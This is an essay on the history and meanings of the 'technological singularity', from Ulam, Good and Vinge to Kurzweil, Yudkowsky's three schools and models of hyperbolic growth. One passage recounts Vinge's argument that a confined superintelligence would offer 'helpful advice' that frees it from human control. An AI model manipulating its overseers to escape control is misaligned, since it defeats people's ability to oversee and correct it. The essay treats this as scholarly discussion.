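# The Technological Singularity: What the Word Means and Whether It Helps Us Discuss the Growth of Intelligence

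## The origin of the word and the people who spread it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines, or humans with enhanced minds, become so much more intelligent than we are that change exceeds ordinary expectations. Most versions of the idea involve superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all fields. Writers have used "singularity" for several claims that are not obviously compatible. Much of the confusion began with the earliest texts, in which each author borrowed a word or an argument from someone else and changed it.

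All of these texts use the idea of a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its next input. For example, when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the loudspeaker plays the sound back louder, and within a second a howl fills the hall. In writing about the singularity, the output is a better tool or a better mind, and the next input is the effort to build an even better one.

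The simplest loops produce exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same proportion in each equal stretch of time. Suppose a computer performs one million operations a second and engineers double its speed every two years. The speed reaches 32 million operations a second after ten years, about a billion after twenty, and about a trillion after forty. The last doubling adds as much speed as all the earlier progress combined. Although this growth is dramatic, the speed does not reach infinity on any date, and no year differs in kind from the year before.

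In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a curve breaks. The function 1/x has one at x = 0. Its value grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it has no value. Technology could speed up forever without following a curve of that sort, which is easy to forget once people start using the word.

### A remark in an obituary

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped create game theory and modern computing, died on 8 February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam wrote a long memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam writes that this progress seems to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could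 not continue in its familiar form. He gives no date or mechanism, and he does not mention intelligent machines there, although von Neumann had spent his last years on the theory of automata.

In the sentence just before, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In that context, the remark sounds at least as much like a worry about what people would come to care about as a forecast of thinking machines, though one sentence is weak evidence either way. It is uncertain whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's, since Ulam describes what a conversation "centered on" and does not quote his friend. He was also working to a deadline, and in a letter of 30 December he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft "in haste", though he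 expected time for changes (Ulam, 1957).

The term may be more exact than it looks. In complex analysis, 1/x tends to infinity near its singularity at zero, but near an essential singularity a function approaches no value, not even infinity. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "inducing a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. This technique cannot extend a function through an essential singularity. If Ulam chose both metaphors with care (a guess, but both come from the same branch of mathematics), then the singularity is where von Neumann's own way of forecasting fails. Ulam rates that way of forecasting highly for the years around the Second World War, but notes that it failed afterwards, when von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely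 likely and almost immediate.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument that most people now connect with the singularity developed separately and under another name. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, lectured at IBM in December 1958, the year of Ulam's memoir. IBM issued a printed version the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it, Good already describes machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurs. He expects people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines, and he leaves open whether the result will be utopia or extermination.

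The widely quoted statement came six years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces more intelligence. Good concludes that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations of this conclusion sometimes omit the condition. The quotation site organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence with a full stop before it.

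B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, since "the usual method" of making human brains is easier. Good agrees that such a machine would be a poor bargain, but thinks it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He therefore treats the step from human to superhuman intelligence as largely a matter of money, though he gives no evidence for the factor of two. Starting from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he suggests that the ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", but remarks that the value could be positive or negative.

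Ulam wrote of technology in general speeding up, whereas Good attributes the change to a single invention, and his loop starts only once that invention exists. Good's tone also differs from Ulam's. He opens his paper by asserting that human survival depends on the early construction of the machine. He says little about the world afterwards, though he does ask, of the machines that ultraintelligent machines will design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vernor Vinge later made that question central to the subject.

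Both lines of thought had precursors. Mahendra Prasad, in *AI Magazine*, credits the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, with the first hypothesis and the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. In a 1909 essay, the American historian Henry Adams divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before: 300 years for the mechanical phase, about seventeen for the electric, and about four for one he called ethereal, after which thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. John W. Campbell described something like the singularity in his 1932 short story "The Last Evolution". In a 1951 passage quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and that even if we could turn it off at strategic moments we "should, as a species,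 feel greatly humbled". Adams is the closest of these to the later meaning of "singularity", because his shrinking phases end on a definite date. Turing is the closest to Good, though in that passage he does not describe the more intelligent machine building another.

### Vinge joins the word to the argument

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a column in the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the central passage, in which Vinge writes that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted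 space-time at the center of a black hole".

Vinge takes the comparison from physics, and in that passage he mentions neither von Neumann nor Ulam. He later said that he looked for precursors when he wrote the 1993 essay, so he may have connected the idea to von Neumann only afterwards. His use of the physics is a little loose. A black hole's singularity is the central place where the equations of general relativity break down. The event horizon, the surface from inside which no light escapes, hides the singularity from us. Vinge uses the word "singularity" to describe a barrier we can't see past, but that barrier is the horizon, so writers who speak of an "event horizon" in history have in effect corrected his comparison.

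Vinge was writing partly as a novelist. He says in the column that if greater minds are coming soon, a writer cannot extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible. His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids this problem by following a few people who survived an unexplained event that removed everyone else and may have been a singularity.

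Vinge (1993) made the full case ten years after the column, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed AI as one of several routes to it.

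Vinge takes the mechanism from Good. Once intelligence greater than human drives progress, progress speeds up, and part of that progress is the creation of still more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale". In his famous passage, Good describes machines building better machines but does not say how long each round takes. Vinge adds that the time from one system to its improved successor keeps getting shorter. He calls the result an "exponential runaway", although a loop whose rounds keep shortening can grow faster than any exponential, as a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows.

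Vinge quotes both Ulam and Good in the essay and disagrees with each. He says von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though Ulam's sentence doesn't establish this. He adds that von Neumann was apparently still thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it we would get only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbs. He thinks Good captured the essence of the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

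Vinge therefore denies that Good's condition, that the machine be docile, could be met. He asks us to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. Over some years of our own time, we would surely come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set us free. He also thinks that building rules into the machine would not work, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave it less able than machines without them, and human competition would favour the unrestricted ones. Good had opened by claiming that our survival depends on building the machine, while Vinge subtitled his paper "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

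The evidence for Vinge's dates is weaker than their precision suggests. He bases them largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but acknowledges that informed people disagreed widely about how much hardware a mind requires. At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants expected computers to match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. With one doubling every two years, as in the example above, engineers would close the smaller gap in about twenty years (2012) and the larger in about sixty-six (2058). Vinge gives readers a prediction to check. If the second minority was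 right and the singularity never came, he would expect hardware improvement to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complexity of design work. A golden age would follow, but it would also be an end of progress. He also quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built in the twentieth century, though only seven years of the century remained when Vinge wrote.

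Vinge distinguishes two strengths of superintelligence in the essay. Weak superhumanity is a mind of ordinary human quality that runs very fast, while strong superhumanity is a difference in quality. He illustrates this by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living." He thinks most speculation assumes the weak kind, and that the strong kind is the better guide to what would follow.

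Vinge also gives a prominent place to intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with drugs, genetics, implants or tools rather than building a separate artificial mind. He includes very ordinary tools, and guesses that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expects amplification to be much easier than pure AI because it builds on a working human mind. Good had touched on the same idea when he wrote that, until an ultraintelligent machine exists, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together.

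It is hard to tell how strongly Vinge meant the claim about unpredictability, because he kept changing it. In 1993 he said that at the singularity "our models must be discarded". In *Wired* in 1995, in a remark recorded by Elon University, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 2001 interview they were unknowable only "in some sense". In his notes for a conference talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he made the still milder claim that what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". He also explained the name there by two analogies. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, though "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and in physics it is a place where the rules profoundly change. This late version of the claim is much easier to defend than the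 one from *Wired*, but it is a weaker reason for so dramatic a word, since the printing press also made the future less predictable. Vinge considers comparisons with the printing press, agriculture and fire, and suggests that the closest is perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals.

### Kurzweil and the wider public

Other people had meanwhile begun to use the word differently. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes M. Stiegler in the magazine *Analog* in 1989, who credits the idea to Vinge and describes the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. This is close to Ulam's remark, but it leaves out what Vinge thought essential. By 1994 a contributor to *Science Fiction Eye* was mocking talk of the singularity as an illness whose sufferers called microelectronics a doomed industry. In September 1998 Vinge joined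 a discussion on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for people who hoped to surpass human limits through technology. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) begins with a post about whether posthumans are understandable, so even enthusiasts did not treat as settled Vinge's claim that we cannot foresee what follows the singularity.

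The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He argues that technological change accelerates because technology builds on itself, and that its progress follows smooth curves that one can extrapolate, even past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil kept Vinge's word and his idea of superhuman minds, but by forecasting beyond that point he mostly abandoned Vinge's claim that our existing models must be discarded there.

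Kurzweil also described a slower transition. Vinge thought that things would be very different "very soon" after the first human-equivalent intelligence, while Kurzweil's two dates are sixteen years apart. In the 2005 notes, Vinge classified Kurzweil's book as describing a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. A "hard takeoff" might last less than 100 hours and arrive without obvious precursors. Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he compared to a natural disaster.

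Organisations took up the name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. In 2009 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, announced Singularity University, an unaccredited institute that taught leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to humanity's large problems. Its programme does not depend on anyone creating a superhuman mind, though Vinge lectured there on group minds in 2012. A *New Yorker* writer in 2011 credited the term to Kurzweil and explained it as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind or stronger. Kurzweil, however, expects artificial intelligence to match humankind in 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045.

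Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024 and kept both dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that the computing power for human-level AI would be available before 2010, but ten years later he expected human-level AI by 2040. Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check because he has not changed his dates, though that doesn't make them right. Leaders of AI companies declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun, which was nineteen years before Kurzweil's date for it but within the range Vinge had predicted.

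## Three different claims made under one name

By 1998 some of the people who talked most about the singularity had noticed that they meant different things by the word. In the email discussion by Finney and colleagues, the economist Robin Hanson complained that many people saw big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He tried to hold everyone to Vinge's version, since people associated the word most with Vinge. Vinge replied with a version so general that Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

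Yudkowsky (2007) sorted discussion of the singularity into three schools of thought in a short post, which his institute, MIRI (2007), published on its blog that September. He gave each school a core claim, a bolder strong claim and one or more named advocates. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noting the three groups earlier, in 1998. Yudkowsky's distinction between core and strong claims is still worth keeping, because most of the problems come from the strong ones.

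### Core claims and strong claims

The core claim of accelerating change is that technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. People tend to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives, which on this view is too little. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler as advocates. The core claim would justify predicting more change in the next fifty years than in the last fifty, but only the strong claim would justify Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045.

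The event horizon claim, which Yudkowsky ties to Vinge, starts from the fact that human brains have produced all our progress so far. It holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from our world. The strong form adds that you can't know what a superhuman mind would do unless you are at least as intelligent, so the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess at its level.

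The chess example does not fully support the strong claim. Someone who could not predict any of the moves in a game between Deep Blue and a club player could still predict the winner with near certainty. Hal Finney had made a similar point on the email list in 1998. Insects understand nothing about human society, but butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us. Their instincts amount to a crude but often adequate prediction of the few things about us that affect them.

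In his replies to his critics that year, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild version very credible. He still intuitively favoured the strong version, though he admitted he had no "killer argument" for it. He had also begun to take seriously a tamer picture of a superhuman mind, in which the self-aware part might be no deeper than a person but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. We could imagine such a mind fairly well.

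The intelligence explosion is the claim made by Good and Yudkowsky. Its core idea is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that significantly raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with brain implants, for example, might use their extra intelligence to design better implants. In the strong form of the claim, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

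The threshold of one is easier to see with numbers. Suppose engineers make 100 improvements to a system, the improved system finds 95 more, and each later round yields 95% as many as the one before. The loop dies out after about 2,000 improvements. If each round instead yields 105% as many as the last, the loop never dies out on its own. This small difference in yield decides whether the process stops, but not how fast it runs. At 105%, the number of improvements per round doubles about every fourteen rounds. That takes fourteen years if a round lasts a year, and two weeks if it lasts a day. So the strong claim also depends on generation time, the time from one system to its improved successor. Yudkowsky covers this by adding that progress would drop from the timescale of human neurons to that of transistors.

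### Where the strong forms collide

Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to make predictions about 2099, even though superhuman AI arrives well before then. The strong event horizon claim rules out such predictions because minds beyond ours would be making the decisions after that AI arrives.

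The same forecast conflicts with the strong explosion claim for a different reason, which is how soon the progress would come. If superhuman AI arrives in 2049, extending the old curve gives 25 more doublings by 2099, or a factor of about 33 million. If the new minds thought a thousand times faster than human engineers, and thinking were the only bottleneck, they would get through the same 25 doublings in eighteen days rather than fifty years. Thinking surely isn't the only bottleneck, since someone has to build the factories.

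The event horizon and explosion claims, the third pair, also conflict, though Yudkowsky's example leaves them out. The strong explosion claim is a prediction that minds more intelligent than ours will keep building still more intelligent minds until they approach some physical limit. Nobody could know this if the conduct of those minds were absolutely unpredictable. They might stop after one round, perhaps because they feared losing control of their successors, as many people fear losing control of our own successors.

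The claims can be combined without contradiction if each is limited in where it applies. Vinge more or less did this in 1993, when he used hardware trends to estimate when superhuman intelligence would arrive and described an "opaque wall across the future" beyond that point. Kurzweil cannot combine them this way, because he extends his trend curves past that point.

### Usages outside the three schools

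The three claims leave out much of what people call the singularity. David Wood's *The Singularity* (2023) lists four usages, beginning with Singularity University's. Wood says the school basically uses the word to mean the disruption that follows when a new technology, such as digital photography, becomes more useful than the old one. The school calls the cause "exponential technology". Suppose that a digital camera starts at a hundredth of a megapixel and doubles its resolution every year. Film companies can ignore it after five years, when it has about a third of a megapixel, but not after ten, when it has about ten megapixels. The rate of improvement never changed, but the camera became good enough for customers to care. This is a useful lesson for a company, but such a disruption can happen many times.

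When Kurzweil announced Singularity University, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov complained that three schools of thought already competed for the word, as Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* reported. The university uses the word in a sense close to accelerating change, but applies it to one product at a time.

Wood's second usage is Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, in which technology irreversibly transforms all of human life and we become primarily technological beings, perhaps with some biological parts. The merger is an outcome, and accelerating change is Kurzweil's reason for expecting it. A reader could accept all his growth curves and still doubt that people will want to merge with machines. In the third usage, AI replaces us as the most intelligent thing on the planet, and our fate depends on it as the fate of gorillas now depends on us. The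 fourth usage is Vinge's. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Wood distinguishes it from the third mainly by the wider range of routes that Vinge allows. A larger difference seems to be that the third usage concerns who is in control and Vinge's concerns what we can know, since a machine could rule us and still be perfectly predictable.

Wood's own definition combines several of these ideas. He defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasts at most perhaps a decade, and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. He writes that all four parts matter. This makes the definition precise, but an event could easily fail to meet it. If the same AIs transformed the world over fifteen years, or in a way that someone had foreseen, it would strictly not be a singularity.

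Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further and collected nine meanings. Five of them fall roughly under Yudkowsky's three claims: accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and a "prediction horizon". The other four are less familiar:

- A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, such as humanity becoming part of a larger organism.
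- A complexity disaster is a crisis that comes when growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability of a system.
- An inflexion point is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down.
- Infinite progress means that the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time, which few people, if any, think plausible.

Sandberg also separates fast versions from slow ones, and local versions, in which one small group takes off alone, from global ones, in which the whole economy changes together. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Nikola Danaylov, 2012) nearly doubled the number of definitions.

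The inflexion point is the strangest definition on the list, because it makes the singularity the start of a slowdown. Yudkowsky dismisses the version in an old Extropian FAQ as only a definition, with no premises or consequences. That seems fair to the FAQ but not to Theodore Modis, whom Sandberg lists under the same heading. Modis fitted evolutionary turning points to an S-shaped curve and placed the present about halfway up. His argument has a premise, that growth has a ceiling, and a consequence, that progress will slow from here on, though both could be wrong.

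Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, thinks accounts of the singularity differ less than they seem to. He concedes that they conflict, but finds that all careful accounts include superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Of these three features, acceleration is the doubtful one. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If people score 100 on some scale and machines start at zero and gain one point a year, machines overtake people after a century without ever speeding up, and that would still be a turning point in history. Eden's list adequately describes what most authors expect to happen together, but it doesn't show that the three features must occur together.

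### Four invented cases

We can distinguish the claims by asking, for each imaginary history below, whether its events would be an instance of what each claim describes.

Suppose that from 2030 to 2130 engineers halve the cost of computing every two years, and other technologies improve at their own steady exponential rates, but nobody builds or becomes a mind beyond the best humans. By 2130 computing is about a quadrillion times cheaper. This history fits the accelerating change claim, except that the strong version also includes dates for AI, and any date for superhuman AI read off the cost curve would have been wrong. The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims both start from a superhuman mind, which never appears in this history. The history would therefore refute the forecast that such minds are coming soon, but it would give no evidence about what they would do.

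In the second history, a laboratory in 2040 builds a machine that surpasses the best people in every field, including machine design. The machine then spends twenty years trying to design a better successor and fails, because the next step is too hard even for a designer better than any human. There is no intelligence explosion, but the core of the event horizon claim fits, because a mind beyond ours now drives progress. Vinge regarded a very rapid rise as only a "plausible side effect" of superintelligence, so this could be a singularity in his sense but not in Good's. We can't judge the accelerating change claim until we know what happens to the curves. They might even bend upwards, because the owners could copy the machine. Sandberg's survey of growth models suggests that copyable minds would make growth extremely rapid, even if no copy were more intelligent than the original.

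For the third, imagine that forecasters in 2035 publish a schedule in which an AI system takes over the design of its successors in January 2041 and three further generations follow after twelve, six and three months, with superintelligence by October 2042. The last page describes what the superintelligence will do in its first decade, such as moving heavy industry into orbit and leaving governments in place. All of it happens. This is an intelligence explosion, and it refutes the strong event horizon claim, because people of ordinary intelligence foresaw what superhuman minds would do. Without the last page, the forecast would not refute that claim, because it would predict only when superintelligence arrives. The core event horizon claim could survive in either case, because a future can be both very strange and correctly foreseen. The success supports accelerating change if the forecasters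 extended a smooth curve, but they may have reasoned from the details of how each system designs the next, and Yudkowsky does not expect an explosion to follow a smooth exponential path.

Finally, suppose that a nuclear war in 2032 destroys most large governments, and nobody can say what the world will look like in 2050. This war counts as a singularity if the word loosely means a point beyond which we cannot predict, but not under the exact form of the event horizon claim, which requires a superhuman mind. Vinge distinguished such catastrophes from technical progress from the start. He names nuclear war among the physical catastrophes that might befall a species in a passage from his 1983 column, quoted by Transpolitica, and then writes that nothing makes its future so unknowable as technical progress itself. The war does fit Ulam's remark about human affairs ceasing to continue as we know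 them, if the bomb counts as part of the accelerating technology he had in mind.

| Invented case | Accelerating change | Event horizon claim | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century of exponential progress, no superhuman mind | Yes, except for any dates set for superhuman AI | No | No |
| A superhuman AI that cannot improve itself | Undecided; depends on the curves | Yes in the core form; the strong form needs total unpredictability | No |
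| An explosion that people accurately forecast | Only if the forecasters extended a smooth curve | Strong form no, if they foresaw what the minds would do; core form possibly | Yes |
| A future that war alone makes unpredictable | No; the curves break | No | No |

For each claim, the table has a row where it alone gets a yes, so none of them can be inferred from another without further argument. Muehlhauser (2012) discusses an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law will continue or that technological trends are exponential. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" interchangeably. Refuting Kurzweil's curves therefore does not refute Muehlhauser or Chalmers.

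### What would count as evidence

Accelerating change is the easiest of the three to check, because people can publish a curve and compare it with what happens. The strong claim would gain support if costs stayed on the curve while the underlying technology changed, and if new inventions arrived close to their predicted dates. It would be weaker if the curve flattened with nothing to replace the old technology, or if the curve held but the inventions did not come.

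Wood gives reasons to expect the second kind of failure. One popular argument projects that around 2045 a $1,000 computer will match all human brains combined. Wood objects that transistors are shrinking more slowly than before, that software breakthroughs don't follow a simple curve, that one breakthrough can lead to far more progress than anyone expected (he cites neural networks around 2012), and that progress depends on a stable society. Some of these factors would make AI arrive later than projected, and others earlier. His objections weaken the strong claim but leave the core claim largely unaffected.

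Historical data on growth are hard to interpret. Hanson found that the output of the world economy over two million years fits a few eras of steady exponential growth, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. If he is right, growth has sped up enormously over the long run, which fits the core claim, but it did so in jumps between eras. Sandberg notes that the rate is roughly constant within each era, which contradicts the idea that growth has been accelerating recently. Lists of historical turning points are even harder to interpret. Modis used his list to argue that we are halfway up an S-curve, while Kurzweil re-plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. Sandberg also warns that recent events seem more dramatic to us and are better recorded.

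The core event horizon claim includes a forecast that superhuman intelligence is coming, and in 1998 Vinge proposed signs to watch for. If it was not coming, he expected large software projects to keep failing, because software's effectiveness might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness. If it was coming, he expected engineers to abandon fully deterministic design for methods closer to biology, research groups to stop running short of scientists, and technological unemployment to become persistent. The neural networks now at the centre of AI fit the predicted change in design methods rather well, since engineers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. These signs are evidence about whether superhuman minds are coming, but not about whether we could understand them.

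No one can test the strong form directly until a superhuman mind exists. After that, successful forecasts of its behavior, if detailed enough to rule out luck, would refute the claim that it is absolutely unpredictable. Failed forecasts would support the claim only weakly, because people are already bad at forecasting. A better test of Vinge's mild version would compare the same forecasters' accuracy on the same sorts of question before and after the new minds took charge of research. A sharp fall in accuracy would support the mild version, while no change would be evidence against it.

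Sandberg doubts that historical growth data can support or undermine the intelligence explosion, because such data can only reveal a process that is already under way. Better evidence would come from observing AI systems improve themselves. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Suppose that AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors, with the number of researchers and chips held constant. If each generation then arrived sooner than the last and brought an equal or larger gain, that would be strong evidence for an explosion. Shrinking gains from increasingly able designers would be evidence against it. The inputs need to be constant because, if a laboratory halved its generation time while buying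 four times as many chips, the extra chips alone might explain the speedup.

Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggests watching for feedback loops with increasing returns and for progress towards AI or brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. Progress towards AI or emulation is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion than it may seem. As with the superhuman machine that fails to improve on itself, a world full of copied minds could grow very fast without any mind designing one more intelligent than itself.

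## Whether the growth is singular in the mathematical sense

None of the three claims requires any quantity to become infinite, although a mathematician would expect that from the word "singularity". The computer scientist Ed Felten therefore considers the name misleading. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he argues that a literal singularity would need machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential, with a doubling time that shrinks to zero. He knows of no theoretical basis for expecting this, and adds that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially over time.

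Felten's conclusion is sounder than his reasons for it. Hardly anyone expects a literal infinity, but some very simple models of self-improvement do produce one, and the world's population grew faster than exponentially for much of history. Sandberg complains that the name also misleads people into dismissing the whole idea as physically impossible, because they assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one.

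### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The usual model represents a system's capability by a number, A, and makes the speed at which A grows depend on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate of change of A. The constant k scales that rate, and the exponent r determines how strongly it depends on current capability. If A doubles, the rate of improvement doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2. When r is 0, the rate stays the same and A rises in a straight line.

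Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. With r = 1, the solution is A = e^(0.5t), where t is the time in years. A doubles every 1.4 years, reaching 2.7 after two years and 148 after ten, and is finite at every time. With r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.5t). A is 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and three quarters. At two years, the bottom of the fraction is zero and A has no value. This is the "divide by zero" that the writer Ramez Naam objects to in the word "singularity." This growth is hyperbolic, and the curve approaches but never touches its asymptote, the vertical line at year two.

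*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that the model reaches infinity at a finite date for any exponent r above 1, not just 2. In the example above, that date is year 20 if r = 1.1 and year 200 if r = 1.01. If r is exactly 1, the model never reaches infinity. Whether the model has a singularity can therefore depend on a difference in r too small to measure.

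Toby Ord of Oxford University explains how economists estimate r in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). The paper describes models in which AI systems do all the research and A measures their computational efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency doubles the AI labour. Twice the labour produces less than twice the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The models express the first effect as an exponent λ, which is at most 1, and the second as β, so that r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, r is 1.3 and A reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.8, r is 0.9 and growth is slower than exponential. Ord notes that this is strictly a labour explosion, since the systems need less computation to run but don't become more intelligent.

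### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In these models, anything faster than an exponential reaches infinity. Ord shows that this follows from the choice to raise A to a power, and that other equations behave differently. He writes the rate of growth as f(A), which can be any function of A, and adds up the time that each further gain takes. At a rate of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is therefore

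t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, A becomes infinite on a finite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

In the example with r = 1, every doubling takes 1.4 years, so infinitely many doublings would take an infinite amount of time. With r = 2, the doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to the two years found above.

Doublings can also speed up forever without their times having a finite total. Ord's main example is dA/dt = A log A, where log A is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. These times shrink towards zero roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of such a series eventually passes any limit. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.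 A is 6.6 after one year, has 45 digits after five years and has more than 6,600 digits after ten. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it is finite at every date. Felten is therefore right that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero, but that condition is not enough to produce one.

This kind of growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learned from one another. Kurzweil made a similar argument in 2003, in an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes. He said that a network with twice as many users serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only logarithmically. Although Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the singularity, he was arguing against a mathematical singularity. He preferred this form of growth partly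 because it avoids infinity. In a remark that Ord quotes, he doubted that a finite world could ever give us unlimited knowledge or computation.

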